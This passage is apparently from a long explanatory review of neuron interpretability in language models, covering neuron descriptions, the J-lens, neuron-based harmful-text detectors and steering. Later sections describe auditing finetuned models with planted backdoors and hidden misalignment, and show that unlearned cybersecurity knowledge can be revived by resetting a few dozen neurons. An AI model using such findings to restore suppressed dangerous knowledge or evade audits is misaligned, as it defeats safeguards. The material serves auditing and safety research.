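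inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Instead of fixing the number of neurons, the study fixed the rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep. In Gemma 3, Google's family of open models, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it had to keep rose about twentyfold. The number also rose in the other three families of dense models, which are models without separate experts:

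| Family | Parameters | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 100× | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 23× | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 7× | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 4× | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The two studies are compatible, since the share can fall while the number rises. The share describes how selective the activations are, but the amount of reading depends on the number. At five seconds per description, reading the descriptions of about 286,000 neurons would take almost 400 hours for a single token.

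Few questions require reading all of these neurons, however. A neuron may help keep the average loss low but have little to do with the answer a researcher wants to explain. Shilov and colleagues' group for choosing words after "an" had only six units. The 2.9% limit also allows a smaller absolute rise in loss for larger models, because they usually start with a lower loss. A 2.9% rise is 0.087 on a loss of 3 but 0.058 on a loss of 2. This could explain some of the growth in the number of neurons, though probably not a twentyfold increase.

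inneratom-ai raises two further points about mixture-of-experts models. Tigges and colleagues left one expert untouched, a shared expert that processes every token. Once its neurons count, their procedure keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the active neurons together reduces the share needed for the same loss to 12%, which is still a small minority.

Neurons in experts may also look more selective than they are, because they only receive the tokens that the router sends to their expert. If the router sent mostly legal text to one expert, its neurons could seem specialised in law because of that sorting. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective as they did with the router's groups. inneratom-ai has not yet applied this check to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B,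 where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is. The study measures how many neurons matter rather than how many have one job, so inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to test Cammarata's 90%.

### Predicting a neuron from its description

Tigges and colleagues also tested how well short descriptions capture what the neurons do. They grouped each neuron's activations into "modes" according to which earlier neurons caused them and how they affected later neurons. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. For example, a neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for "Tornado".

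Grouping by cause and effect avoids having to decide whether two topics are similar enough to count as one. But it can put very different texts in the same mode if the network processes them in a similar way, so a neuron with one mode may still respond to what a person would call several concepts.

AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. In the detection test, a language model judge read a description and a passage and predicted whether the neuron would fire. The judge was right 95% of the time when the test mixed passages that activated the neuron with random text.

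An overly broad description can score well when the test compares activating passages with random ones. For example, a hypothetical neuron might fire only on "Colorado" but be described as "US states". Given 100 passages that activate it and 100 random ones, a judge using that description would correctly accept all the activating passages. If 2% of random passages name a state, it would also correctly reject 98 of the random ones, for an accuracy of 99%. But if "Colorado" occurs in 1 passage out of 1,000, only 1 in 20 passages that name a state would activate the neuron. Testing the description on passages about Utah or Texas would reveal the mistake.

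An accuracy of 95% is therefore good evidence that the descriptions identify the right general area, but not that they are narrow enough. The same problem arose with the "year 2000 and 2001" neuron. Checking for it would require, for each description, passages that nearly fit it and passages that fit it but come from unusual contexts. This is similar to Wilam's second set of prompts, which contains the same word in a different role.

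The simulation test is more demanding because the description has to predict the strength of each activation, and the test measures the effect on the model. Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron, replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description, and measured how much of the damage this repaired. The predicted values repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired in their set-up. If removing a neuron did 10 units of damage and at most 8 were repairable, this would repair about 5.8 units, or 58% of the total.

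This is much better evidence that a description captures something the network uses than a correlation would be. However, the 73% applies only to high activations, not to the weak ones between the 3rd and 97th percentiles. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence outside that range, and that the descriptions were more precise for stronger activations.

The agents could also use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. A completely wrong description would be unlikely to pass this test, but one that is too broad might. For example, if a neuron responds only to Colorado, an agent given the description "US states" could activate it by listing all fifty.

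All these results depend on the texts as well as the neurons. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts Tigges and colleagues used and suggests harder ones, including gibberish, attempts to bypass a model's safety training, and prompts with new patterns that the model must learn on the spot. The post also proposes that a description should tell us more about what the model will do than reading the prompt would. That standard is hard to meet for a neuron that fires on "Colorado" in a text about Colorado.

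### Who checks the describer

In most of these tests, language models both write the descriptions and use them to make predictions. This isn't entirely circular, because the tests compare the predictions with the neuron's real activations. If the describer and the simulator both wrongly treat a neuron for Wednesday as also responding to Thursday, a test that includes Thursday will reveal the error. But these tests can't show whether a person would understand the description the same way the simulator does.

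Researchers can test a describer on artificial neurons whose meanings are already known. Atkinson and Feucht describe how Chandan Singh, Aliyah Hsu and colleagues tested a method called SASC this way. Their artificial neurons were functions whose output rises as a text gets closer in meaning to a chosen phrase, such as one about sarcasm. SASC recovered the right phrase 88% of the time, and about 67% of the time when the researchers added a lot of noise or restricted the texts it could learn from. Atkinson and Feucht caution that the texts came from the same dataset as the phrases, which may have made the task easier. The artificial neurons also have only one meaning each, so success on them doesn't show that a describer would find a real neuron's second meaning.

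Labels are harder to trust when they haven't been checked against the neuron. The *Neuron Persona Library* is a website that records how Qwen3-8B answers "Who are you?" while one neuron is pushed strongly up or down. It covers all 442,368 neurons in both directions. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. When neuron 271 in layer 7 was pushed up, the model replied, "I am a smallpox virus." Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, sorted the replies into categories and wrote the labels, and according to the site, no human has checked them.

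Even a small error rate would matter, because fewer than 4% of the replies received the persona label. If Haiku wrongly gave that label to 1% of the replies without a persona, about 8,500 of the 34,220 labeled replies, or a quarter, would be mistakes. Under strong pushes, about a third of the replies also change when the only difference is which other prompts the computer processes at the same time. Clear personas are more stable, and 536 of 580 reappeared in three such reruns.

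Checking Haiku's labels would be fairly easy, because each one describes a single short reply. At fifteen seconds each, a person could check 300 randomly chosen labels in 75 minutes. But even correct labels would not make the library a guide to what the neurons normally do, because even the weakest push adds a vector half as long as the model's typical residual-stream vector, and all the replies answer the same question. The smallpox label describes the model's reply when someone forced neuron 271 up. The neuron may never respond to text about smallpox, and checking this would require running the model on such text and measuring the neuron's activation.

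## Choosing neurons without labelled examples: detecting harmful text

The texts that activate a neuron show only one side of what it does. The other side is its effect on later layers, and for a hidden unit of an MLP block that effect is simple to write down. The block multiplies each neuron's activation by one column of the matrix $W_2$ and adds up the results:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h') = \sum_n a_n w_n + b_2$$

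The vector $w_n$ is the same for every text, so a neuron can only add a positive or negative multiple of it to the residual stream. The activation $a_n$, which depends on the text, sets that multiple. Shilov and colleagues credit a 2021 paper by Geva and colleagues with the view that a neuron detects a pattern in the text and promotes certain words in response.

Shone and Dunlap published two posts about the idea on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog in November 2026. In the first, they examined how consistent neurons are when judged by what they add. In the second, they used both sides to choose neurons that detect harmful text, without labelled examples.

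### Reading a neuron's output as words

In Llama-3.1-8B, $w_n$ is a list of 4,096 numbers that a reader can't interpret directly. To produce words, a model multiplies its final-layer vector by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. An older technique, the logit lens, applies the same matrix to vectors from earlier layers, which works only if all layers use the same coordinates.

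The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for differences between layers. An Anthropic paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it in 2026. The method considers a tiny change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and calculates how the final-layer vector changes at that position and every later one. A matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, describes this effect. A single prompt would mix the model's general tendencies with the details of that prompt, so the method averages over positions and 1,000 prompts:

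$$J_\ell = \text{mean of } \frac{\partial z_u}{\partial x_t} \text{ over all prompts and all positions } u \geq t$$

Here $x_t$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $z_u$ is the final-layer vector at position $u$. Leaving out a normalisation step, the token scores for a neuron's vector are $W_U J_\ell w_n$. Suppose the residual stream has only two dimensions, the neuron's vector is (0.5, −2), and the later layers on average swap the two coordinates. An activation of −3 adds (−1.5, 6) to the stream, which reaches the final layer as (6, −1.5). With three made-up tokens, the two lenses give different answers:

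| Token | Its row in $W_U$ | Logit lens | J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | (1, 0) | −1.5 | 6 |
| Peter | (0.8, 0.2) | 0 | 4.5 |
| table | (0, 1) | 6 | −1.5 |

The logit lens ranks "table" first because it doesn't account for the swap. The sign of the activation also matters, since without the factor of −3 the J-lens would rank "John" last. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026), which applies the lens to other fixed directions, therefore reports both the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens.

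*U-Space* (2026) points out that computing the average Jacobian, unlike training a probe, optimises no parameters. It still requires estimating many numbers from a sample of text. *jspace-lenses*, a set of ready-made lenses, has a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix for each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, or about 537 million numbers in all. The Anthropic paper reports that its qualitative results hold when the number of prompts changes.

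However, the lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token. Its readouts are noisy and mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of a model, and in the last few layers they mainly show the next word. If the same proportions hold for Llama, the lens is of little use for about 150,000 of Llama's 458,752 neurons. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) also reports that the derivatives are concentrated where the change and its effect are at the same position, and at a few other positions. It treats the rest as noise and proposes building the lens from only the largest derivatives.

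### One neuron for two people called John

Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the model is recalling the name of John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it is recalling the author of the fourth Gospel. Passages on the two subjects have almost nothing in common, so a reader who saw only those passages, and not the neuron's output, would call it polysemantic. As noted earlier, the neuron's automated description doesn't mention the name.

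The neuron promotes "John" by subtracting its vector, $w_n$. Shone and Dunlap report that its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so the second reading is negative whenever the gate is open. A positive activation therefore requires both readings to be negative, and a closed gate lets little through. For example, a gate reading of −1 and a second reading of −2 give an activation of only about 0.54. The highest-scoring tokens for $w_n$ are the ones that a positive activation would promote, so this neuron hardly promotes them.

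The example is a favourable case for reading outputs because layer 28 is close to the end of the network, where vectors are closely tied to the next word. It also shows that a consistent output need not correspond to a single concept, since the two Johns have little in common except their spelling. Producing the word "John" could count as a single function, but knowing this would not help someone find neurons that respond to Christianity.

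Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is a narrower claim than that 99% of neurons have one meaning. A neuron that fires on unrelated texts but always adds the same word, like the one for "John", doesn't count as contributing two concepts at once. Nor does a neuron that adds one concept when its activation is positive and another when it is negative, since it never adds both together.

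A share of firings can also differ a lot from a share of neurons. Suppose 50 of a network's 1,000 neurons add two unrelated concepts whenever they fire. If those 50 fire on 1 token in 1,000 and the others on 1 in 100, the mixed neurons would account for only about 0.5% of a random sample of firings, but about 5% of a random sample of neurons. A sample restricted to strong activations would give little information about weak ones.

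Deciding whether two concepts are unrelated takes judgement, as it did for Cammarata's 90%. The J-lens also shows only part of what a neuron adds. According to the Anthropic paper, most of the features a model represents lie outside the space the lens covers. A neuron could add "John" and something that has no single-word name, and its readout would still appear to show a single concept. Tigges and colleagues concluded, for a different model, that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

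Two other findings in the same post make output readings more useful. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons' outputs keep roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers. This doesn't make the J-lens unnecessary, because the middle layers could share coordinates with one another and still differ from the final layer. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Removing the "John" neuron alone would therefore be a poor test of whether its reading is correct.

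### Choosing neurons for a detector

Suppose a moderator wants to find messages that explain how to make a bomb. A keyword search for "bomb" also returns messages about bath bombs, and it misses a recipe that names only the chemicals. A similarity search turns the query and each message into vectors and returns the messages closest to the query. It finds messages worded differently from the query, but it also returns news reports on the same subject. A trained classifier learns from labelled examples which messages count as harmful.

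For the neuron-based alternative, Shone and Dunlap ran open-weight models on the text and used the activations of selected neurons. Either an agent running on Claude, Anthropic's language model, or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, based on the passages that activate each one most, its automated description and its J-lens readout. Neither method needed labelled examples of harmful and harmless text.

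The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

This order is what one would expect. A neuron's activation depends on the context of a word, which a keyword search ignores. But "harmful" is rarely one topic, and a classifier can learn how to combine several signals. Here are four messages and two made-up neurons:

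| Message | Neuron for explosives | Neuron for instructions | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to make a bomb | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| News of a bombing | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Cake recipe | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Weather forecast | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The explosives neuron alone ranks the news report first. Adding the instructions neuron ranks the dangerous message first, and an agent could choose both neurons from their descriptions. But if the second neuron's activations were ten times larger, the cake recipe would rank first, with a score of 70 to 56. Dividing by each neuron's spread on ordinary text, as Wilam does, would correct for scale without labels. Labelled examples would still be needed to learn that one neuron should have twice the weight of the other.

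A detector depends on when a neuron fires, so the passages that activate the neuron are more direct evidence than a readout of the words it promotes. The readout can be misleading, since a neuron that promotes "explosive" may fire on text about volcanoes.

Readouts may still reveal neurons that a search of activating passages would miss. The Anthropic paper found that after a model has been trained to act as an assistant, reactions such as safety concerns appear in its J-lens readouts while it is still processing the user's message. A neuron that promotes words of refusal could detect many kinds of dangerous request, even though its activating passages would share no topic. Such a detector would rely on the model's classification of what is harmful, so it would repeat the model's mistakes.

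An earlier study, *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024), built a detector that uses the activations of "safety neurons" to predict whether a response will be harmful before the model starts writing it. The study also found a large overlap between the key neurons for safety and those for helpfulness, though the two require different activation patterns. Knowing that a neuron is involved in safety is therefore not enough to tell which of its activations are worrying.

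### What labels are still needed for

The main advantage is that adding a new concept takes very little work. Choi and colleagues had to describe Llama's neurons only once, and anyone can search the same descriptions for any number of harms. Labelling 2,000 training messages at 15 seconds each takes more than eight hours, so fifty kinds of harm would take over 400 hours. For a new or rare kind of harm, there may not be 2,000 messages to label.

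Choosing neurons by their descriptions also avoids a weakness of trained classifiers. If most of the harmful messages in a training set are questions, a classifier may learn to rely on question marks and still score well on test messages from the same collection. Choosing neurons without that collection keeps its quirks from influencing the choice. A test set from the collection therefore favours the classifier, and testing both methods on messages from a new source would be fairer. Kadir and colleagues' detectors show how far a score can fall on new data.

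"Without labels" means without labels for the concept in question. Claude's standard for what counts as harmful comes from its training, and the automated descriptions come from models that researchers trained to write them. Any errors in those descriptions carry over to the choice of neurons.

A moderator can set the detector's threshold without labels by flagging, say, the top 1% of ordinary messages. This determines how many messages people have to review, but measuring how many harmful ones get through requires a set of messages known to be harmful. If the detector catches around 80% of harmful messages, about 250 known examples are enough to estimate that rate to within 5 percentage points.

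The selection must not use those test labels. If a researcher tried ten ways of choosing neurons and kept the one with the best test score, the choice of neurons would depend on the labels.

Once 250 labelled messages exist, though, one could also train a classifier on them. It then matters in practice how many labels a classifier needs to outperform the neurons. Training classifiers on 10, 50, 250 and 1,000 examples would show this, whereas a comparison with a fully trained classifier can't. If the neurons stayed ahead until 1,000 examples, they would be valuable for most new harms, but if a classifier passed them at 50, they would mainly be useful on the first day of a new harm.

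A detection score tests only the chosen neurons, so a good score doesn't show that they are the best ones either. With labels available, a program could rank every neuron by average precision on half of the messages, then compare the top few with the agent's choices on the other half. If the top few scored much higher, that would mean the agent had missed better neurons because of the descriptions or readouts it relied on. Even the best possible detector would show only that the model encodes the concept, not that it uses those neurons.

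### Steering with a neuron's vector

Interventions on the output side test that second claim more directly. To steer a model, a researcher adds a vector to its residual stream while it writes. The vector usually comes from training or from labelled contrasts, but Shone and Dunlap used neurons' own output vectors and found that they steered behaviour about as well as trained methods did. This supports reading a neuron by its output, although steering usually takes a much larger push than the neuron gives by itself. Even the weakest pushes in the *Neuron Persona Library* are half as long as the residual-stream vector. If that vector has length 20 and the neuron's output vector has length 0.5, the push has length 10, which is the same as raising the neuron's activation by 20. For a neuron that normally peaks at 2, that is ten times its maximum. Pushes this large can also make a model go off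 topic, as it did in 35,074 of the library's replies, or about 4%.

### Auditing finetuned models

Finetuning, which adapts a finished model through further training, can introduce behaviour that the model's users don't know about. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron in the original. They tested this on models that researchers had deliberately given a known flaw. Some had a backdoor, which is a behaviour that only a particular cue triggers. Others had become broadly misaligned after narrow training, or had picked up a trait from another model's outputs even though the outputs seemed unrelated to it. Comparing the neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. Some of the auditing methods work from the weights, which helps with backdoors because ordinary prompts may never trigger them. Shone and Dunlap also found that finetuning reuses functions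 that neurons already had, so descriptions written for the original model should remain useful. Because the flaws are known, researchers can check the results against a correct answer, which they can't do for most neuron rankings. But an auditor needs the original model for the comparison, and a planted flaw may be easier to find than an unintended one.

### Unlearned knowledge that was still there

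Shone and Dunlap applied the same comparison to "unlearning", which is finetuning meant to remove dangerous knowledge. They used public models trained to forget material related to WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 describes the results in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). When the models had to choose A, B, C or D, some were right only about 25% of the time, no better than guessing. The researchers then ignored the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the four answers. In 14 of 23 models, the correct answer still ranked first on most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

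A model with no knowledge of the subject would rank the correct answer first about a quarter of the time if all four options looked equally plausible. Some wrong options may be easy to rule out without special knowledge, so the proper baseline could be higher. The score of an untrained reader, or of a model that had never seen the material, would help set the baseline.

Resetting neurons to their state before unlearning provides a separate test. In a few models, resetting only a few dozen of each model's roughly 460,000 neurons (about 0.01%) made some of the suppressed correct answers rank first again. The facts could have been still in place, with a small group of neurons blocking them, which would reconcile this result with the finding that facts are spread over many neurons. A control could reset other neurons that unlearning had changed just as much, since resetting neurons that had barely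 changed would do nothing whatever their role.

According to 凤凰网, the methods hid the knowledge in two main ways. In the models that looked most successful on the ordinary test, text about cybersecurity acted like a backdoor's trigger and disrupted the model's internal computation. Four other methods (gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR) let the answer form and then suppressed it near the output. They strengthened neurons that were already active on all kinds of text, typically by a factor of 3 to 50, and by up to several hundred with TAR.

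Some of the evidence involves a direction rather than individual neurons. Unlearning had shifted the models' internal vectors on cybersecurity questions, largely in a common direction. For two unlearning methods, K-FADE and CUT, removing that direction raised the share of questions with the correct answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%.

Earlier work had reached a similar conclusion without examining neurons. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger finetuned unlearned models on some of the facts that unlearning was meant to remove, then tested them on others that could not be deduced from the first set. Accuracy returned to 88% of its level before unlearning.
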